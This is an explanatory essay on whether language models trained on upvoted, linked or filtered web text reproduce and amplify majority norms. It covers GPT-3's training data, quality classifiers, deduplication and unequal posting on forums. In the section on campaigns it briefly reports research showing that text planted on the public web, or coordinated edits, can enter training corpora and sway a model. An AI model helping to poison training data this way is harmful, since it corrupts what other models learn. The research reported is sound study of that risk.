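# Whether language models trained on popular online text reproduce majority norms

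## How a language model learns from online text, and the argument about norms

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text that people wrote for one another, much of it from the web, such as forum threads, news stories, encyclopedia articles, product reviews and arguments. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind.

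People's writing conveys norms as well as facts. A norm is a standard of conduct that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow, such as queuing at a bus stop or not asking a colleague's salary. For training, developers often favour text that readers upvoted or linked to, or text that resembles it. The models may therefore reproduce the norms of a majority, and give popular material even more weight than it had on the web. Whether they do is an empirical question, and a person can consistently answer it differently from the moral question of whether it would be wrong.

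### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. Their example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program draws one of these words at random, with those numbers as the odds, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the draw was "all", the leading candidates are now "the" at 0.77 and "your" at 0.17. The chance of getting "all the" in two draws is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about one in three. A program can also take the top word every time. It would then write "all" on every run, although the model gave that word less than half of the probability. (Strictly, the units are tokens,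 which are words or pieces of words.)

The probabilities come from training. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a game that goes back to Claude Shannon's work on prediction around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after every miss. The model predicts each word of a real document from the words before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the correct word will get a higher probability in future. The algorithm is designed to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. The loss is 0.82 when that probability is 0.44, and 2.53 when it is 0.08.

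This penalty is lowest on average for a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that a certain opening occurs many times in that text, and that "yes" follows it in 70 percent of cases and "no" in 30 percent. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. The average penalty is 0.69 for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9.

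The training procedure does not test whether a sentence is true or fair. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn from text that roses and dahlias are flowers, and that it can learn in the same way to associate professors only with men if "he" follows "The professor said that" in enough sentences.

### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next word in a huge corpus of text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens it to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. A base model will continue either side of a web forum argument, and to do so plausibly it must track what each participant wants and how each one writes.

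A base model does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin report that when researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it returned "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation of the text, since a list of classroom tasks might well go on that way.

In post-training, the later stages of training, developers tune the model to answer requests. They first train it on sample instructions paired with good responses. Then they show it pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and adjust its parameters to favour that one. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a parent going to the cinema asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The preferred answer declines and suggests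 a babysitter, while the other cheerfully asks for the daughter's name. Norms enter a second time here, through the choices of whoever marks the answers. Developers also reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics, where norms of conduct matter little.

The result is an assistant, a helpful character that the model plays by default. Researchers are still studying how much of that character comes from pre-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity in each. The activity differed most between characters that resemble the assistant, such as reviewers and consultants, and fantastical ones, such as bards and leviathans. For one model they could also examine the base version, and the main differences between roles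 were nearly identical there. They conclude that the assistant is a blend of character types. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) draws out the implication, still a hypothesis, that the assistant's values come from fragments of many speakers in the pre-training text and that developers do not choose them from scratch in post-training.

Post-training does change a model's predictions, though, sometimes in unexpected places. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a user's coin flip decides whether the assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task, and the model predicts what the user will type. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair. The post-trained version gave substantially more probability to whichever side led to the harmless task, even though standard post-training adjusts a model only on the assistant's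 words, not the user's. An assistant's output therefore reflects both its corpus and its post-training.

### The 2020 symposium on GPT-3

Philosophers took up the subject when language models received little post-training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design. GPT-3 was a base model, and the researchers tested it without tuning it for any task. They gave it an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and let it continue the text. Models of late 2026 still predict tokens but differ in nearly every other way. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists over ten trillion tokens of text and over a billion images, with sources that include some users' chats, machine-written text and preference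 data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports gains in coding, office work and new mathematical reasoning.

On 30 July 2020 the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short essays by nine philosophers, including Amanda Askell and the guest editor, Annette Zimmermann. Several contributors asked what sort of thing GPT-3 was. David Chalmers thought it looked less like an agent than like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Shannon Vallor denied that it understood anything, because she saw understanding as a labour that people carry on with others over a lifetime. Justin Khoo wanted the law to restrain bots that flood public discussion.

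Regina Rini, who works on moral and social cognition at York University in Canada, predicted that people would soon ask whether a program like GPT-3 was a new digital self or an overrated answering machine. Both descriptions leave out how it works. Rini called GPT-3 "a statistically abstracted representation of the contents of millions of minds", to the extent that those minds had expressed themselves in writing. It was trained on Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and news stories, and it produces text that follows the most likely patterns in what people tend to say. A person who types a question to GPT-3 is therefore coming as close as anyone ever has "to literally speaking to the zeitgeist", the spirit of the age, rather than contacting a unique digital soul.

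Rini then considers what will happen once such programs are everywhere, and argues that they will be useful because they blend in with people online. It will hardly matter whether they could pass a strict Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation alone. Most dealings between strangers online are already brief and transactional, and people who get the directions or the joke they wanted do not check who supplied it. Rini expects the novelty to wear off, as the telephone's did, and some melancholy to follow, because if others cannot tell your words from a machine's, they may read them without knowing or caring whether a person wrote them.

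The last step of the essay's argument is a loop. The text that the machines learn from now includes people's worries about the machines, and then the machines' own echoes of those worries. Synthetic opinions also fill social media feeds, and they affect people's sense of public opinion because people form it roughly from what they come across. Rini suggested that people will in time allow for this influence, as they already allow for opinion polls, or for the Overton window, the range of positions that the public treats as respectable. Rini professed not to know whether it will then seem worthwhile to express a view on a public question, when every view is only input to "endlessly recursive semantic cannibalism". The essay ends with a joke that if enough people write think pieces about the problem, GPT-4 will have some convincing answers.

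In *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, a summary for Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), Zimmermann highlighted Rini's passage about the millions of minds as a corrective to the excitement at the time. Five years later, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans presented a related, more developed idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), comparing language models to markets, elections and bureaucracies. A price or an election result condenses what many people know or want into something usable, but loses most of the detail. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) adds that models may distort what they pass on, either arbitrarily or systematically.

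An election has published rules for who may vote, how often, and what it takes to win. Rini writes that GPT-3's speech is "only us speaking" but gives no comparable rule for how much each person's words count. Someone who posts forty times a day puts more words into the corpus than someone who never posts, and a page that a developer's filter removes adds none.

### The argument in six premises

Rini's essay describes a condition without objecting to it. Turning that description into an objection takes further steps, and other contributors to the symposium supplied material for some of them. C. Thi Nguyen feared that developers would select training data by upvotes and view counts, and Zimmermann warned against treating the social status quo as the baseline. Nobody in the symposium put together the full argument, which runs as follows.

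1. Training favours popular text. Popular text is text that drew votes, links, readers or copies, whatever share of people agree with it. Developers let more of it into the corpus, or run the model over it more often.
2. Popular text expresses majority views. What the much-upvoted post or the much-linked page treats as proper conduct is what most people think proper.
3. A model repeats the views in its text in proportion. If seven documents in ten support a position, so will about seven in ten of the model's answers. The name for this is reproduction.
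4. Tuning and use raise the commonest view above its share. Post-training, and the ways in which products and people draw answers from a model, push seven in ten towards ten in ten. This is amplification.
5. To repeat a view is to uphold a norm. A model that tells people what one ought to do helps to keep that standard in force, and does not merely report that others hold it.
6. Upholding existing norms in this way is objectionable.

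People chose the texts and could have chosen others. With this further premise, which is easy to accept, the conclusion is that someone is accountable for the choice.

In the argument, reproduction and amplification happen at different stages. Pre-training is supposed to give the model the mix of views in its corpus, and later stages are supposed to tilt that mix. The two claims are therefore compatible, although a model cannot match the proportions of its text and exceed them at the same time.

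Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about whether grown children should take in their ageing parents, and 700 are in favour. A base model that answers yes 70 percent of the time reproduces the corpus. If developers turn it into an assistant that answers yes 95 percent of the time, the assistant amplifies the majority view in the corpus. But if a survey of the country where most of the users live finds that only 45 percent of adults agree, the assistant has amplified a view that most adults there don't share.

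Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The votes that make text popular might come from a small, unrepresentative group, in which case a model that copies the text faithfully would reproduce a minority's norms. Even if the text matches the public's views exactly, the model might answer in different proportions, for instance because it adopts whatever character the prompt sets up. Amanda Askell observed that if a prompt introduced Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 would continue as Sarah and praise it, and if the prompt introduced Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 would continue as Bob and disparage it. A model might also copy the proportions without exaggerating them, or exaggerate them without upholding the norms, as a guidebook can describe a country's table manners without enforcing them.

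Some of these failures would damage the argument more than others. If popular text turns out to express minority views, the demand that someone answer for the choice of texts would still stand, and might be stronger, but the complaint would no longer be about majorities. If repeating a view does not uphold a norm, the moral objection has no basis, however lopsided the output. Corpus counts, surveys and experiments can in principle settle the first four premises, but not the sixth. A reader could accept the first five premises and still welcome the result, believing that a program so many strangers consult should keep to standards most of them already share.

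## How popularity enters the training data

The argument's first premise is that training favours popular text. Developers who describe how they chose their web pages mention votes, links, numbers of copies, and resemblance to text that people have already approved. Resemblance is only indirectly related to popularity, since a page that nobody has read can resemble one that thousands of people upvoted. These signals affect the corpus in different ways, and some matter much less now than they did in 2020.

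### Votes in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Reddit is a discussion site where users post links and comments and vote one another's posts up or down. A post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. To build WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, describes this rule and an extended version of the corpus, WebText2, which adds links from ten more months and contains 20.3 million documents.

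The threshold of three karma was low because Reddit gives a new post one point automatically, so a page needed a net gain of only two votes to be included. The rule excluded pages that nobody had shared on Reddit, which is nearly the whole web, but it did not distinguish mildly popular shared pages from very popular ones. People also vote on the post, not the page it links to, and they may upvote a link because the article appals them.

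WebText is not publicly available, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) examined OpenWebText, a public replica, and found that 1 percent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5 percent each, ahead of the Washington Post and the New York Times. The links tended to come from the busiest subreddits, such as those for politics and world news. A large newspaper publishes hundreds of articles a week, and each one can separately earn the three Reddit points needed for inclusion.

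GPT-3's training text included WebText2, Wikipedia, two collections of books and a filtered part of Common Crawl, a free and growing archive of billions of web pages. Brown and colleagues gave each source a sampling weight, the share of training that comes from it, instead of sampling in proportion to size. These weights set how often each text appeared in training. The table shows their figures and each source's share of the whole collection, calculated from the sizes.

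| Source | Billions of tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of training | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

On average, the model was trained on each WebText2 page 2.9 times and each Common Crawl page 0.44 times, so more than half of the Common Crawl pages were never used. That is a ratio of about 6.6 to 1. The columns do not quite agree, because 22 percent of the 300 billion training tokens is enough to go through WebText2 about 3.5 times, which would make the ratio 7.9. Either way, a few votes on Reddit gave a page more than six times the weight of a page that had only passed the filter. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise text it is trained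 on repeatedly, in exchange for better text on average. In their acknowledgements, they thank the people who took part in "indexing or upvoting the content".

Other developers used similar weights. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a larger model that got 19.3 percent of its training data from OpenWebText2, another public collection of Reddit links, and was trained on that collection 3.6 times over.

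Votes clearly influenced which pages entered GPT-3's training data, but it is less clear what those votes measured, because voters can see how others have voted before them. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this effect in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a news site whose users rated one another's comments. They randomly gave some new comments a single fake upvote and others a single fake downvote. The fake upvote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final scores by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct the fake downvotes. The experiment covered comments on one site, not links on Reddit, but the same effect would matter a good deal under a rule that admits a page at 3 karma, because one early vote can push a post most of the way there. A high score would then partly reflect how the first few people voted.

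### Links and the crawl

Common Crawl's software finds pages by following links, and it fetches only some of the pages it finds. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) draws on an index that lists how many of each site's addresses Common Crawl knows of and how many it has fetched. Stefan Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, reported that Common Crawl gives priority to domains with high harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when a domain can be reached in few clicks from more of the web. Well-linked sites therefore have an advantage before developers filter the data, and a forum that few other sites link to may be missing from every corpus that starts from Common Crawl.

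Links already shape what a crawler collects, and developers could add to that advantage by selecting for links again when they filter the pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested whether this helps. The project, known as DCLM, is a testbed in which researchers filter the same pool of Common Crawl pages in different ways, train otherwise identical models on the results and compare the models' scores on a fixed set of tests. The DCLM team sorted pages into five equal bands by PageRank, a score for how central a website is in the network of links, and trained a model on each band. These five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, while a model trained on a random mixture of all the bands scored 27.8. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the link data described whole sites rather than single pages. Still, the test gave developers no reason to select for links again, and the team dropped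 the idea.

### Resemblance in the GPT-3 filter

Most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, and votes affected this text indirectly. Brown and colleagues chose which pages to include using a quality filter. The filter was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. They gave it WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good text, and unfiltered Common Crawl for contrast. The classifier then scored every Common Crawl page by how closely it resembled the good text.

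Pages were then selected at random, with odds that depended on their scores. Under the published formula, a page with score s had a 1 ÷ (2 − s)⁹ chance of being kept. A page with a perfect score of 1 was always kept, while one with 0.9 had a 42 percent chance, one with 0.5 less than 3 percent, and one with 0 about 1 in 500. Brown and colleagues wanted to keep some pages unlike their examples of good writing, and they chose the exponent to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText. Reddit's voters thus influenced GPT-3's training data in two ways, through the pages they approved and through the pages that looked similar. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

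Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description to find out whose writing it lets through. They trained it to distinguish a mix of equal parts OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books from Common Crawl, and it classified new documents with 92 percent accuracy. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These articles have no famous authors or editors who might complicate the results, and the researchers could use each school's address to match it with census data on the surrounding area.

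Articles scored higher if they came from bigger schools, from cities, and from places with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect is small on its own, but they add up. A doubling of home values goes with one extra percentage point on a school's average score, and so does a rise of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree. The researchers' model predicts a gap of about 11 points between two public schools of equal size if one is in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults nearby have degrees, and the other is in an entirely rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. Location accounts for 7 of those points. All the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and the sample covers only schools that used one particular website template. The numbers are therefore not a precise estimate for American teenagers,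 let alone for the web, though the direction of the effects is hard to dispute.

Subject matter affected scores far more than geography. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

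The scores also had little to do with other standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues compared 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy with 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. They scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. The examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement), while the exam question made an enormous difference: answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points above answers to the question used for comparison. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction and long fiction scored well, but poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. (The researchers do not treat the prizes as neutral, and note that white authors had won 84 percent of them.)

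This is strong evidence that selecting text for its resemblance to approved text favours certain subjects, registers and places. The study did not record what position each article took, so it is not yet evidence that such selection favours certain opinions. Average scores were higher in counties that leaned Democratic, but those counties also tend to be more urban. A filter that responds to topic and tone would presumably admit a formal, third-person defence of an unpopular custom, and it might reject a chatty first-person column full of advice that nearly everyone accepts. This matters for a question about norms because people pass on many norms in that chatty form.

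### Filters from 2024 to 2026

Most of the more recent filters whose workings are public come from open projects. The largest companies publish much less about how they choose pages, so it is uncertain how widely they use the same methods.

DCLM's filter learned partly from Reddit votes. *DataComp-LM* describes a classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of good example from ordinary web pages. Some of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a largely machine-written collection of instructions and answers. The others came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers paired each question with its top-scoring answer and used the pair only if the answer had at least five karma and the question had at least three comments. They then scored the whole pool with the classifier and kept the top 10 percent.

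They also trained classifiers on the older examples of good writing and compared the results. Language models trained on pages chosen by the Reddit-answers classifier scored 41.0 on the project's main set of tests. The score was 37.5 when the classifier was trained on a mixture like the one behind GPT-3's filter, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone, and 34.7 with Reddit-linked pages alone, which relied on the original signal, Reddit votes on links.

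The winning classifier is a poor stand-in for Reddit's voters, because much of what it learned is the format of a question followed by a reply. It works from words and short phrases, and *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the single words that raise a page's score most. "Why" comes first, followed by "Answer:", "assistant.", "Question:" and "Describe". *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier in the same way and found nonsensical scripts among the pages it rated as certain to be good, and well-written, informative pages among those it rated at zero. A program of this kind can barely distinguish an upvoted answer from a downvoted one. It also had no opportunity to learn the difference, because the contrasting examples in its training were ordinary web pages, not unpopular answers.

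Other developers have since adopted the classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus that uses it alongside a second, new classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a model from the Allen Institute for AI with open training data, describes a new version trained on the same two sources and two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Since 2020, then, the approved text has shifted from pages that people shared with one another towards questions answered by a machine.

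Other filters don't use votes. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, for which the developers prompted the language model Llama 3 to give web pages up to five points for educational value. The instructions concern teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page earns points for introducing concepts from the curriculum, for clear and consistent writing and for not being too advanced, even if no one has ever visited it. Because running a large model over the entire web would cost too much, a small classifier is trained to imitate Llama 3's ratings and scores the remaining pages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses this approach, keeping the original instructions and adding only information about the page's language.

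A model's training data depends on ratings and also on how much of the corpus developers give each subject. The *Olmo 3* team divided its web pages into 24 topics, such as politics and adult content, and ranked each page only against others on the same topic. To set the topics' shares, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their results to predict which mixture would do best on tests that emphasize science, mathematics and code. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software than the web does, and the team did not consider how much people like to read about each topic when setting the shares.

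Wikipedia was also used less heavily in training Olmo 3 than in training GPT-3, which went through it 3.4 times. The pool of text for Olmo 3 contained 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The final pre-training mixture used 2.51 billion tokens from these sites, which was about two-thirds of one pass and 0.04 percent of the mixture. A later stage of training used 100 billion selected tokens, of which 3 percent were reading-comprehension questions that a model had written from Wikipedia passages. Another 5.9 percent were multiple-choice questions that a model had created from posts and comments in academic subreddits. Such questions preserve little of what Reddit users thought of one another's conduct.

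### Copies and repetition

Text can also be popular in that people copy it. A hundred newspapers may run the same agency story, which would then appear a hundred times in training data taken from the raw web. But copies alone are a poor sign of popularity. According to *Olmo 3*, duplicates in Common Crawl also come from repeated crawls of the same site and from standard passages such as page headers.

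Developers remove copies in a step called deduplication, which counteracts this kind of popularity. The Olmo 3 team started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, left 9.8 billion. The team then cut passages that recurred across the remaining documents, which left 9.7 billion, a quarter of the original number. The team knew that deduplication discards some information about quality, because earlier research had found that pages with more copies tend to be slightly better.

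Other corpora keep more duplicates. The DCLM team used a looser method to remove them, and when it checked its finished corpus of 3.2 billion documents with a stricter method, 85 percent were marked for removal. The duplicates did not seem to hurt the models' performance. How much weight a widely copied text has in training therefore depends on how developers remove duplicates, a technical choice that they make for efficiency and that differs by corpus.

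After removing repetition from the data, the Olmo 3 team added some back for highly rated pages. Within each topic, it sorted the pages into 20 tiers by score and used a curve to set how many times each tier would appear in training, up to seven. The report's example leaves out the bottom 40 percent and includes the top 5 percent seven times. The team did this because selecting and repeating pages worked better than selecting alone. Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens and has a trillion to choose from. Selecting alone would take the best 250 billion once. Selecting and repeating might take three copies of the best 50 billion and one copy of the next 100 billion, which gives the same amount of training from only 150 billion distinct tokens.

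*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same scheme, also with 20 tiers. In its tests, the best setting kept the top three tiers for the smallest models and the top six for the largest. If that trend holds, bigger models will do best when trained on a wider range of text, and a low rating will exclude fewer pages.

Olmo 3's developers repeat some text in training, as was done with WebText2 in 2020, but more heavily, since the model can see the top tier seven times. The repeated pages are those that resemble Reddit answers and chatbot replies, whether or not anyone liked them. The second half of the first premise, that developers train the model on some text more often, is therefore true of Olmo 3, but it is much more doubtful that this text is popular.

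### Campaigns

If votes, links or a site's reputation affect what models learn, people have a reason to fake them. A group can make a post look popular by coordinating its votes, and the experiment with fake upvotes suggests that genuine voters would then raise the post's score further. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted on the public web can survive developers' filters and enter a training corpus, though they did not study faked votes.

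This sort of influence need not involve deceit. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a small group of volunteers who had made 125 edits on 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare within the site's rules. The researchers briefly trained a small model on passages from these edits and an equal number of random Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. For questions about companies' treatment of animals, the ten most influential passages all came from the group in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies, the group's passages were no more influential than expected by chance.

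The study's design weakens this finding. Because the random passages had nothing to do with animals, the test cannot show whether the group's particular slant mattered or whether any text about animal welfare would have had the same effect, as Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the model's extra training consisted of the group's work, whereas in a real corpus those edits would be a few pages among billions. The researchers also measured predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users. Still, the case illustrates that a text can carry weight in training because of where it appears, even if few people wrote it, read it or agreed with it.

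### Nguyen's argument about thin measures

C. Thi Nguyen predicted in 2020 that developers would choose their data by crude standards, because any large institution can aim only at what it can measure. Nguyen's essay for the Daily Nous symposium is about art rather than norms, and its first example is Netflix. The company can measure how many hours its customers watch and how quickly they get through a series, but it cannot easily measure whether a film has given someone a new emotional perspective. Nguyen connects this with James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, which argues that states and corporations manage the world through standard quantities and overlook whatever varies from place to place.

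Nguyen argues that to train a model to make good art, a developer would have to sort good from bad in a collection far too big to sort by hand. The developer would need a test that is easy to apply and works everywhere, and would probably end up using upvotes, view counts or search rankings. Nguyen calls such measures thin, and gives games as a warning. Games can let players explore a political system or play freely, but addictiveness is the easiest thing to measure, and much of the industry already aims for it.

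The reasoning applies fairly well to norms. Whether it is rude to ask a colleague's salary depends on the country, the office and the friendship between the two people, but a post's vote total records none of these. It also does not show whether voters agreed with the post or just found it funny.

Nguyen's guess about which measures developers would use has proved less accurate. None of the open corpora described above selects pages by clicks or viewing time, and votes influence selection mainly through one family of filters, and only indirectly. Filters like FineWeb-Edu seem at first to avoid the problem, because a developer can write any standard into the instructions, even a subtle one, and a model will apply it to a page's content without counting anyone's reactions.

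In practice, the model's judgement loses most of its subtlety because it is reduced to a score from 0 to 5, which a small classifier then learns to predict. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three such classifiers on 100,000 web pages that a language model had rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose for all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu, and between 5 and 7 percent of pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing. With FineWeb-Edu, scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. The classifiers therefore favour pages written like a well-known site, even though this resemblance is not one of the scoring criteria.

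The large model's ratings are also partly at fault. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below the large model's. These were the pages whose scores the rewriting had changed most, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.

A filter that matches human judgment more closely might not be selected either. In *DataComp-LM*, 16 graduate students and professors of AI marked about 500 documents as useful or not for training a model. One filter used a language model to judge whether a document was well structured, informative and free of harmful content. This filter matched the human judgments best. Given one document that people had approved and one that they had rejected, it ranked the approved one higher about 82 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the classifiers that learned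 from examples. But models trained on the documents it selected scored 28.5 on the project's tests, while several of those classifiers led to scores above 31. The team chose the filter that led to the higher score, as nearly any developer would.

A benchmark score is a thin measure in Nguyen's sense. It is easy to compute and the same everywhere, and it covers reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, with mathematics and code in newer versions. At least in the open projects, developers now use it instead of upvotes to choose which pages a model is trained on, but it does not measure what those pages recommend about how to live. A developer who follows it could fill a corpus with majority opinions or with eccentric ones without the score showing it.

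## The majority of texts and the majority of people

The argument's second premise is that popular text expresses majority views. A claim about what "most" people online think could refer to a majority of the texts on a question, of the people who wrote them, of the readers who voted on them, or of a population, such as the adults of one country. The majority view on a question can differ depending on which of these is counted.

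### A town of 1,000 adults

Suppose a town's 1,000 adults disagree about whether parents may read their teenage children's messages. The town's web forum has 10,000 posts, and 100 prolific posters write 7,000 of them. Of these 100 people, 80 think that parents may read the messages, compared with only 40 percent of the other 900 adults. Half of those 900 write the remaining 3,000 posts and half write nothing, and opinion is the same in both halves. Nobody posts more because of their opinion on this question. The only people who vote on posts are the 100 prolific posters and 100 of the other adults, who are typical of the rest.

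| What one counts | Total | Number saying parents may | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 6,800 | 68% |
| Writers | 550 | 260 | 47% |
| Voters | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Adults | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |

Most of the forum's posts say that parents may read the messages, but most of the town's adults think they may not. A model that copied the forum's proportions exactly would produce the town's minority view about two times in three.

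Votes can tilt the text further. If all 200 voters upvote every post they agree with and downvote the rest, each post on the permissive side gets 120 upvotes and 80 downvotes, and each post on the other side gets the reverse. A developer who kept only posts with a positive score would have 6,800 posts in favour and none against. Real voters are less consistent and see only some of the posts, but filtering by score could still remove much of the minority's text even when the majority is modest.

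Let *p* be the share of prolific posters who hold a view and *q* the share of everyone else who does. The view's share of posts is 0.7*p* + 0.3*q* and its share of adults is 0.1*p* + 0.9*q*, so the difference is 0.6 × (*p* − *q*). In the town, that is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 points. If prolific posters are as likely as everyone else to hold the view, the difference is zero, however unequally people post. But a modest difference between the groups can change which side has most of the posts. With *q* at 40 percent, the permissive side has most of them if 55 percent of prolific posters support it.

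Whether real corpora resemble the town therefore depends on how unequally people post and on whether the people who post most have different views. Researchers know much more about the first than the second.

### How few people write most posts

In *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) counted Reddit users' comments in each month of 2021, when about ten million people commented each month. The busiest 20 percent wrote 84 percent of the comments, and about half of commenters wrote just one. Comments were more unevenly distributed in bigger communities. The researchers fitted a formula in which a subreddit with *U* commenters typically gets *U* + 0.33 × *U*^1.27 comments a month. That is about three comments per person in a subreddit with 1,000 commenters and about eight in one with 100,000, and the busiest users write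 a disproportionate share of the additional comments.

The town's figures are realistic too. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of Facebook comments, cites a 2019 count by Gibson in which the top 10 percent of commenters wrote 66.8 percent of the comments, and the top 1 percent wrote 34.5 percent. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, points out that such counts probably understate the inequality because they leave out people who read but never write. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, Iyer (2025) summarises a paper by Lisa Oswald and colleagues that compares outspoken users to the tip of an iceberg. They suggest that platforms show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, which would reveal the silent readers but not what they thought.

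Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel connect this inequality to norms in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), a review of psychology and political science research. They argue in the abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic*, that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline. People who see them can then form false beliefs about what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Assistant Village Idiot's *The Influence of Extreme Outliers at Volume* (2026) quotes the review's figures that 3 percent of active accounts are toxic but produce 33 percent of all content, and that 1 percent of communities start 74 percent of online conflicts. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes Van Bavel as writing that 10 percent of users produce roughly 97 percent of political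 tweets.

The 3 percent figure, which comes from Reddit, is easy to overinterpret. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) re-examined the data behind it in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. An account counted as toxic if, over 18 months, it had posted even one comment that a classifier rated as severely toxic. Those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site, toxic or not. People who post constantly have more chances to post a severely toxic comment, so the figure partly measures how much the busiest accounts write. It also depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. At the loosest setting they tried, 33 percent of accounts counted as toxic.

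Lee and colleagues also tested the effect on readers, in three studies with 1,090 Americans. On average, participants guessed that about 41 percent of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, 13 times the real figure. In the first study, they also guessed how much of the site's content came from such accounts, and their estimate of 38 percent was close to the actual 33 percent. They judged the amount of text fairly well but attributed it to far too many people. They also misjudged a norm, underestimating how many other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content.

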